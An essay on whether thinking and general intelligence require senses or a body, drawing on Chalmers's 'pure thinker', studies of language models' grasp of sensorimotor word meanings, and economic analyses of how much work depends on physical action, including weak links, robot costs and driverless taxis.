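In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues against the thesis that anything that thinks must at some time have been able to sense. He counts bodily feelings as senses and says his arguments work equally well if the thesis includes action. A single possible exception would refute the thesis, and he proposes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images.

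The idea resembles a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully grown and floating in space, with his sight blocked and his limbs held apart so they don't touch. Avicenna was sure the man would still know he existed. As Chalmers notes, the floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses he isn't using.

Chalmers imagines an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. No step in Euclid's proof of this depends on how anything looks or feels. The proof starts from a supposedly complete list of primes. Multiplying them all together and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so the list was incomplete.

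Chalmers argues that if we can coherently imagine a thinker without senses, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a specific reason why it isn't. But imagination can mislead us. Before chemists discovered what water is made of, people could imagine water without hydrogen, though it was never possible. Thinking might similarly depend on the senses in a way we haven't discovered.

Chalmers sees no good candidate for this hidden nature. Some human concepts, such as red, do seem to be partly sensory, but the evidence suggests that mathematical concepts don't depend on any particular sense. Even if every human concept were sensory, a machine's concepts might not be. He adds that a machine lacking only this hidden nature would be doing something so close to thinking that the difference would hardly matter. That is a good answer for anyone interested in what a machine can do, though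 it may not satisfy someone asking whether it really thinks.

This is a good case against the first claim, but it does little to weaken the second. Chalmers himself thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, is no exception, because she could touch, taste and smell. Chalmers also accepts that a pure thinker's thoughts would be limited. He argues only that a lack of senses wouldn't rule out thought in language models, not that they do think.

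### Text, video and action

LeCun, who argued against Chalmers in a debate at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, argues that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). "We need the real world," he said. Models can pass the bar exam, he argued, but we still have no domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He thinks models lack a "world model", which would let them predict the consequences of their actions.

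LeCun doesn't claim that intelligence needs a body, however. His new company hopes to develop world models from video, and a system that learns from video has no limbs and can't affect what the video shows. If the company succeeds, it will show that a machine can learn about the physical world without acting in it.

Acting may still be a better way to learn than watching. Someone who watches enough videos will see that dropped cups often break. Someone with hands can also find out what difference the floor makes by dropping one cup on carpet and another on tiles, while a viewer needs footage of both.

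Demis Hassabis told the same Davos meeting that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. His list of what they lacked included learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning, but not a body.

Chen and colleagues argue that AI models have world models, because having one requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this standard, a model has at least part of a world model if it can predict what will happen to a full cup on a tilting tray. LeCun also defines a world model by prediction. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well models predict, which researchers can test.

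### What models know about bodily experience

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models capture the experiences people connect with words. They used ratings of about 4,442 English words from two earlier surveys, one of 829 people and the other of 3,500. Participants rated, for example, how exciting a word was, how much they experienced what it referred to by smell, and how much through actions of the hand or foot. Four models, all now old, rated the same words.

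For each kind of rating, Xu and colleagues compared a model's agreement with individual people to those people's agreement with one another. The table gives the number of ratings on which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Model | Learned from | General ratings (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
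| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The general ratings cover qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and how easy a thing is to picture.

This standard is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.36, and each person's ratings differ only randomly from the average opinion. The average opinion then correlates with one person's ratings at √0.36, or 0.6. A model that had learned only the average opinion would therefore agree with individual people much better than they agree with one another. Yet only GPT-4 met even this standard for any of the senses or movements.

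Training on images seemed to help models match people's ratings. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation with people's average ratings of concreteness, which is closely related to sight, rose from 0.71 to 0.93. For excitement, which is much less related to sight, it stayed at 0.64. Across all 18 ratings, how closely each was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26% between the two Google models.

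The images may not have caused the improvement, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. When asked what it experienced, ChatGPT replied that it had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much human beings experience each thing. A model can answer this without having had the experience, just as a blind person can know that sighted people recognise lemons by their colour.

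In a follow-up, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, on people's ratings of words. They then compared how the model and people arranged words by sensation and movement, with words linked to similar experiences placed close together. The correlation between the two arrangements rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, and training on ratings of the senses alone also improved the model's results for movement.

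The model therefore learned a good deal about bodily experience from numbers, without having any. But when Wu and colleagues taught it about the senses through questions and answers, its ratings improved much less. A person who learned from questions that shouting involves hearing would normally use that knowledge when giving a rating. The training on numbers may have taught the model more about how to produce ratings than about what the words mean.

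Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that what models can report differs greatly from what they mention unprompted. In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how closely each word was related to colour or emotion. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, not far below the estimated human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models generally did better.

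In another task, the models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues used an AI model to sort the answers into sensation and movement, feelings, social life, and word associations, and checked some of the sorting by hand. They compared the mix of answers for each word with people's. The best correlation between a model and people was 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer answers about feelings. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91.

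The human figures are for groups, so they exaggerate how far the models fall short of an ordinary person. If each group had 15 members, for instance, a correlation of 0.91 between two groups would imply a correlation of about 0.40 between two individuals, and about 0.60 between an individual and a group. The best model's 0.33 would then be much closer to a typical person's score, though still below it.

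The models have evidently learned that abstract words are connected with feelings, even though they seldom mention the feelings. This may be more a matter of habit than of missing knowledge, but habits can matter too. The care assistant is useful partly because she mentions the untouched cup of tea before anyone asks.

These studies concern the meanings of words, and knowing that people associate cups with hands is different from knowing how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are closer to a test of spatial reasoning, because players have to work out how things move and plan a route around obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's success at them shows that planning in a simple space doesn't require a body. But the games are turn-based, so nothing slips or falls while the player is thinking. In the Remote Labor Index, the older GPT-5.5 produced a misshapen bathroom, which suggests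 that skill with more realistic spaces may take longer to develop.

### The alien, the brain in a vat and Stephen Hawking

Chen and colleagues regard the demand for a body as a human-centred bias that people apply only to AI. They give three examples, which Will Conner quotes in the comments at Daily Nous. People would consider both a disembodied alien that communicated by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat to be intelligent. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, but his paralysis did not reduce his intelligence.

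Conner, who says he is no expert, objects that Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative, with technical help, for most of his adult life. Hawking was also 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, so he had moved around normally as a child. His case shows that someone can remain intelligent after losing nearly all movement, but not that a mind could become intelligent without a body.

An adult's brain in a vat has the same limitation. A brain that had grown in the vat without any input would be a better test, but if Chalmers is right about people born without senses, it would probably never think. The brain would have a simulated body if a computer sent it signals like those from eyes and limbs and responded when it tried to move.

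The alien is the best of the three examples against the first claim. If we would call it intelligent based on its messages, having a body isn't part of what we mean by "intelligent". But the example doesn't explain how the alien became intelligent, and its ancestors may have had bodies.

Conner also points out that we might call the alien intelligent without calling it *generally* intelligent. As he understands it, people think general intelligence needs a body because an intelligent system has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to that feedback. This argument is better than simply insisting on a body, but it supports the need for interaction more than the need for a body. A program that runs code, reads the error message and tries again also adapts to feedback.

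### Whether "general" includes making coffee

Another commenter, Daniel Story, finds a different problem with the three examples. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, so their definition is human-centred. If controlling one's movements is among those tasks, the alien can't do them all. Chen and colleagues could reply that "almost all" allows for some gaps, but movement would be a very large gap.

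People who think general intelligence doesn't need a body could also deny that movement is cognitive. Even Harnad, who wanted a test that included robotic abilities, thought that large parts of motor skill might not be cognitive. Researchers who measure AGI disagree about motor control. Burnell and colleagues include it in their list of abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out.

Goldfeder and colleagues criticise definitions limited to cognitive tasks because these seem to exclude physical tasks such as walking. They cite the Coffee Test against Chen and colleagues. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed this test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Goldfeder and colleagues think it shows that language alone isn't enough for intelligence and that people adapt well to unfamiliar places.

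Hawking would have failed the Coffee Test in his later years, but nobody would have concluded that he lacked general intelligence. His illness attacked the nerve cells that control muscles, so he could have known where the cup should go without being able to put it there. A machine's failure likewise suggests a lack of intelligence if it looks for the coffee in the oven, but not if its gripper is too weak.

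A model might fail to make coffee in a kitchen because it lacks hands or because it lacks the necessary reasoning. One way to tell which would be to give it live video of the kitchen and a human helper who does only what it says. If the model found the coffee, noticed that the water tank was empty and directed the helper to make a drinkable cup, its lack of hands would be the main reason it couldn't do the task alone. The helper would still contribute some skill, such as judging how hard to grip a wet jar or when to stop pouring. Anyone who counts that skill as part of general intelligence would have to test the model with a robot.

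## How much economic value depends on physical action

If a model directed a home owner to the source of a leak under the sink, the owner would probably still call a plumber, because finding a leak doesn't stop it. Plumbers and care assistants both sell several things at once, and only some of them involve moving anything:

| What the customer pays for | Care assistant | Plumber |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and dexterity | Feels a man's weight shift as he stands up | Loosens a rusted nut without cracking the pipe |
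| Presence | Is in the building at 3 a.m. if someone falls | Comes to the house within the hour |
| Judgment | Decides whether to call the nurse | Decides whether to patch the pipe or replace it |
| Trust | Residents let her wash them | The owner leaves her a key |
| Legal responsibility | Her employer answers for an injury | She answers for a flood |

An experienced plumber or a good enough model could supply the judgment by video. Perception and dexterity need a person or a robot on site. Presence is harder to classify. A sensor can detect a fall, but a frightened resident wants somebody to come. Trust and legal responsibility don't strictly require a body, but perfect dexterity wouldn't automatically give a robot either.

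There is no good way to divide a plumber's $150 fee among the parts of the job, such as diagnosis and repair. A correct diagnosis without a repair is worth little to the owner, and so is skilled work on the wrong pipe. Yet each part can seem worth nearly the whole fee when the others are in place. Economists therefore tend to count jobs, hours or wages, which are easier to measure but only rough guides to value.

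### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Goldfeder and colleagues explain this paradox by evolution, which made the skills our ancestors needed for survival feel easy.

Evolution also gave these skills to nearly everyone, so exams leave them out, because most exams are meant to tell people apart. If a share p of candidates gets a question right, the variance of their marks on it is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half of them succeed but only about 0.01 when 99% do. An examiner ranking school-leavers wouldn't ask them to pick up an egg without breaking it, because almost all of them would get full marks. A machine that takes the same exam is therefore compared with people on abilities in which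 they differ, but not on many of the abilities they share, which are largely what a care home pays its staff for.

Missing data may explain part of the paradox. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect machines to take over mental work first, partly because people have left so many records of it, such as documents and meeting notes. Data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. People rarely write down how to hold an egg, for example, because few need to be told. If missing data is the main obstacle, enough recordings of people at work might remove it fairly quickly, however long physical skills took to evolve.

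Treating the paradox as a law would be unwise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* describes earlier attempts to draw a fixed boundary around human work, such as claims that machines can't do tasks that people struggle to explain or tasks that need social intelligence. Machines have since done work that many of these claims ruled out.

### Jobs that people can do from home

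The COVID-19 pandemic gave economists a reason to work out which jobs must be done in a particular place. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used two surveys about working conditions and activities from O*NET, a database of American occupations. They ruled out an occupation if the answers showed a clear obstacle to working from home, such as daily work outdoors or heavy reliance on operating vehicles or machinery. They classified the remaining occupations as possible at home and counted the people in them.

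By this method, Americans could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for 46% of wages, assuming that all occupations involve the same hours, so they paid about 45% more on average than the rest. Dingel and Neiman also each judged the occupations by hand, which gave lower totals of 32% of jobs and 42% of wages. The differences between kinds of work are enormous on either method:

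| Group of occupations | Possible at home, from surveys | Possible at home, judged by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100% | 100% |
| Education and libraries | 98% | 85% |
| Law | 97% | 84% |
| Office and administrative support | 65% | 51% |
| Healthcare support | 2% | 0% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 1% | 0% |
| Construction | 0% | 0% |

Dingel and Neiman describe the 37% as an upper bound, because they ignored many things that would make working from home difficult but not impossible. Teachers account for about six of those percentage points. The share varies between countries, from under 25% in Mexico and Turkey to over 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom, although the method assumes that an occupation involves the same activities everywhere.

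A job that someone can do from home may still require much more than reasoning. A client who talks to her lawyer by video is paying for a licensed person who will answer for bad advice. A teacher who works remotely has to keep the attention of thirty children, and results suffered in school districts that taught remotely during the pandemic. Jobs that people can't do from home also involve a lot of reasoning. A plumber may spend half a visit working out what is wrong, but the all-or-nothing count treats her whole job as physical.

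Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite a newer and higher figure from a 2021 study, according to which 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic. They infer that tasks that don't require a body plausibly make up a large share of all tasks. However, a worker who can do some tasks from home may be unable to do others, so the share of workers who could telework is not the same as the share of work that can be done remotely. This may explain part of the gap between the 60% and Dingel and Neiman's 37%, which counts only jobs that people could do entirely from home.

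Kording and Marinescu classify surgery, classroom teaching and live advocacy in court as physical work because these require someone to be there in person, however much thought they involve. By this rule, most of the teachers in Dingel and Neiman's 37% would count as physical workers. The physical share of work therefore depends on whether jobs are classified by where they can be done or by what the customer loses when they are done remotely.

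### A ceiling on output

Suppose that 60% of the time needed to make something is mental work, and that AI makes this part instant. The other 40% still takes human time, so output per hour of human work can rise to at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times its current level. If the mental share were 46%, which is the wage share of jobs that people can do at home, the limit would be about 1.85 times. This second figure is rough because a share of wages isn't a share of hours, but both limits are far smaller than the improvement in AI systems.

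Customers might not see even that gain. Suppose six kitchen designers and four fitters at a firm complete ten kitchens a month. If software takes over the designing and the designers retrain as fitters, the firm can complete 25 a month. If the designers leave, the four fitters still complete ten. Output per worker rises 2.5 times in both cases, but in the second the only change is that the firm needs fewer people.

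Kording and Marinescu apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They combine physical production P and intelligence I in one formula:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, τ is the weight of the physical part, and ρ describes how easily one part can stand in for the other. If ρ is negative, the two mostly need each other. As I grows, I^ρ then shrinks towards zero, and output can never exceed τ^(1/ρ) times P. If ρ is between 0 and 1, more intelligence can make up for a lack of physical production, and output has no ceiling. The table shows both cases with invented values, holding P at 1 and τ at 0.4:

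| Amount of intelligence | Output if the parts need each other (ρ = −1) | Output if one can replace the other (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 5.28 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 40.96 |
| Unlimited | 2.50 | Unlimited |

In the middle column, raising intelligence from 10 units to 100 adds only about 13% to output. Kording and Marinescu call this levelling off "intelligence saturation". Their example is cooking, which needs both a cook and a recipe. They know of no recipe that dramatically increases people's enjoyment of food. Kording told Penn Today that "we kind of need actual stuff" until people move into cyberspace.

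The ceiling follows from the choice of a negative ρ, so it is only as well supported as that choice. Kording and Marinescu borrow the value from research on how labour and capital combine in manufacturing, so it rests more on analogy than on measurement. They also point out that information technology added no more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, despite enormous improvements in computers. This is consistent with a physical limit, but the computers of the 1990s couldn't have designed a kitchen without a designer, so their modest effect may have had as much to do with the abilities they lacked.

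In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise at first as AI takes over mental tasks, because total output grows. They later fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. A care assistant might have better equipment and less paperwork, but she would also compete for shifts with former accountants. Once AI does all the mental work, adding more AI raises wages again until that gain also levels off. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages in the simulation rise without falling in between, then level off.

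### Weak links

Mental tasks can hold up production too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices (a standard operation on tables of numbers) extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will speed up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such "weak links".

The name comes from the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. Computing power is another example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's estimate that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the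 best machines of the early 1970s. Average American income has still grown at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up 50% of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. By the bottleneck formula, one might expect it to double. The difference lies in how easily abundant thinking can make up for scarce inputs. The earlier formula for unlimited code, (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), also works here, with θ as the share of inputs that becomes unlimited and σ as the elasticity of substitution:

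| Elasticity σ | Rise in output when half of all inputs become unlimited |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 19% |

An elasticity of 0.2 therefore reproduces Jones's figure. With an elasticity of 0.5 and everything else in the calculation unchanged, the gain would be more than five times as large, so the 19% is best read as an example of how tight the limit could be.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to learn from history how quickly machines take over the weak links. They estimate that 87% of the growth in American private-sector productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over new tasks. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. To identify which tasks had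 moved, they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines tend to take over the tasks for which human labour is most expensive. In slides for a January 2026 talk, they connect this assumption with Moravec's paradox. People are slow at long calculations, so doing them by hand is expensive, whereas almost anyone can carry a tray upstairs. If the assumption holds, the last tasks to be automated will include many that people do easily and cheaply.

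The forecasts depend heavily on whether AI continues the broad historical pattern. If it does, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth speeds up until calculated incomes become infinite in about 2060. That is impossible in reality, but it shows how much changes once no weak links remain. Even in this scenario, the growth explosion takes more than thirty years.

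In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040 in even the fastest Jones scenario examined there, and predicts that earlier automation will raise it to at least 30%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider dispute to the weight economists give to weak links. A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, supports this. It found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how soon it will arrive.

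### Directing people, then replacing them

The ceilings in these models would rise if AI could increase physical production itself. Davidson and Hadshar think it could do so first by directing people. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, advise them as they worked and coordinate whole sites. They estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

- Individual workers could become about twice as productive, because the best within a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
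- Better planning could make firms about three times as productive, since top firms outperform the average by roughly that much.
- The number of manual workers could double as people left mental work.

These factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. They present the analysis as a rough research note, and each factor looks generous. Firms are productive partly because they hire productive workers, so the first two factors overlap. Some productive firms also have better machinery, which advice can't supply. If everyone in the 37% of American jobs that people can do from home switched to manual work, the manual workforce would grow by about 59%, not 100%. Combining that figure with the low ends of Davidson and Hadshar's ranges for workers (1.5) and firms (1.7) gives a roughly fourfold gain.

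Even a fourfold gain would far exceed Jones's 19%, but it would vary greatly between jobs. A plumber who gets expert guidance as she works might fix more leaks in a day. A care assistant would benefit from a reminder that a resident's left knee is weak, but she couldn't bathe four times as many people in a shift without hurrying them, and part of what residents want is her time. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that such close direction might reduce workers' freedom.

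Robots would relax the limit much further, because robot factories could make more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that with 2017 production methods, it could double its physical output about once a year. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because there are too few workers to staff many more factories. If robots could staff them, far more output could go into growth.

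The change would not be immediate even if a suitable AI appeared tomorrow. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation, which needs a lot of equipment, takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

In response to the argument from weak links, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is the bottleneck formula with 95% of the work automated (1/0.05 = 20). As in the kitchen example, the weakness is that the freed workers must be able and willing to do the remaining task. Former accountants could probably learn to carry boxes, but if the remaining task were surgery, most of them would be no help for many years.

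Binder and Jones also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, such as steel and machines, and deliberately doesn't convert it into GDP. Suppose half of what people value is manufactured goods and half is personal care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If goods became 20 times as plentiful and care stayed the same, the combined value would rise only about 1.9 times. A country's physical output could therefore explode as Binder describes while its GDP stayed closer to Jones's forecast, although the factories alone would transform its military power.

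### Robots in 2026

Binder's forecast assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He reasons that jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He doesn't think hardware is the obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they couldn't see, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have also used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine can do skilled work when something competent controls it.

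Language models now direct robot arms and fly drones. According to Binder, robots trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These are advances on machines that repeat a fixed movement, and they lend some support to the view that a lack of data was holding robots back. But mistakes in folding laundry do little harm, because a robot can pick up a dropped towel and fold it again.

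Rodney Brooks, who built the can-collecting robot Herbert, argued in a 2025 essay that humanoid robots would not learn dexterity by the methods then attracting the most money. Companies were training them on videos of people using their hands, but video doesn't record touch, which people rely on to know how hard they are gripping something and whether it has begun to slip. Brooks also warned that a full-sized walking robot is dangerous to anyone nearby when it falls, a serious drawback in a home for frail people.

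Binder's best reply to the argument about touch is the split hook, an artificial hand with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which shows that a skilled controller can do a great deal without feeling in the hand. But those controllers were people with a lifetime's experience of having a body, and welding is different from washing an old man's face. Touch may be essential for care work even if much factory work can be done without it.

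Researchers in the field regard general physical ability as a goal they have yet to reach. Shanghai AI Laboratory's October 2026 monograph, *Physical AI*, describes the task ahead as moving from "narrow automation" towards more general systems. It examines topics including reliability, working in real time, and transferring skills from simulations to the real world. It also distinguishes successful attempts from sustained output, which matters to a buyer because a film of a robot folding one shirt doesn't show how many attempts it needed, how long they took or how often a person stepped in.

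How quickly a robot pays for itself depends heavily on its speed and how much human help it needs. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour. If it worked at a third of a person's speed, it would do only $10 worth of work an hour. If a remote operator on $30 an hour also had to help for 12 minutes of every hour, that would cost $6 and leave a saving of $4. The robot would then need 7,500 hours to pay for itself, or about ten months without a break. If it needed help for 20 minutes an hour, it would never pay for itself. A care home also couldn't keep it busy all night, because most residents want to get washed and dressed at about the same time in the morning.

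The price of robots matters too, but it falls more slowly than the price of AI. Kording and Marinescu report that the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation, and that the decline is slowing. They estimate that having AI do a given task costs half what it did six months earlier. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of a faster decline in robot costs, recently 40% a year. Small humanoids are already fairly cheap, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. At such prices, a robot's abilities matter more to most employers than its cost.

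Physical mistakes also raise the success rate that a robot needs. The earlier rule for trying a machine first assumed that a failed attempt wastes only the cost of making and checking it. If a failure also does damage costing D, the machine is worth trying when

p > (a + c + D)/(H + D).

Using the earlier notation, suppose that having a person do a task costs H = 100, a machine's attempt costs a = 2 and checking it costs c = 20. If failure does no damage, the machine is worth using when its chance of success, p, is above 22%. That threshold rises to about 93% if a failure causes damage of 1,000, such as a broken basin, and to over 99% if it causes damage of 10,000, such as a broken wrist. A model that writes a faulty program can usually try again at little cost, so it can be useful at a success rate that could be too low for a robot working in a bathroom.

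### Driverless taxis and model cars

Driverless taxis show that a machine can earn money through physical action without general intelligence. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began selling rides in cars with no human driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The cars can't write a letter, prove a theorem or carry a suitcase, but they drive well enough for passengers to trust them with their safety, and the company accepts responsibility for operating them.

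Roads are in some respects easier for a machine to handle than homes, because they have lanes, signs and a code of rules, and a car rarely has to touch anything. The success of driverless taxis is therefore weak evidence about how soon a robot can help someone out of a bath. It is stronger evidence that an employer can automate a physical job before AGI exists, if the job is narrow enough and worth the cost of years of engineering.

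Forecasts of AGI also depend on whether its definition includes physical skill. The forecasting website Metaculus has separate questions on when a "weakly general" AI will appear and when the first "general" one will. A system can meet the weaker standard entirely on a computer, through conversation, language puzzles, school mathematics and a video game. To meet the stronger standard, it must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.

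Besides the robotics task, the stronger question requires a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, high marks across a wide range of subjects, and success at difficult programming problems. Any of these could lead a forecaster to choose a date years later, so the time between the two forecasts is not a reliable measure of how long robots need to catch up. The model car is also a limited test of physical skill, since it comes with instructions and stays still while the robot works on it.
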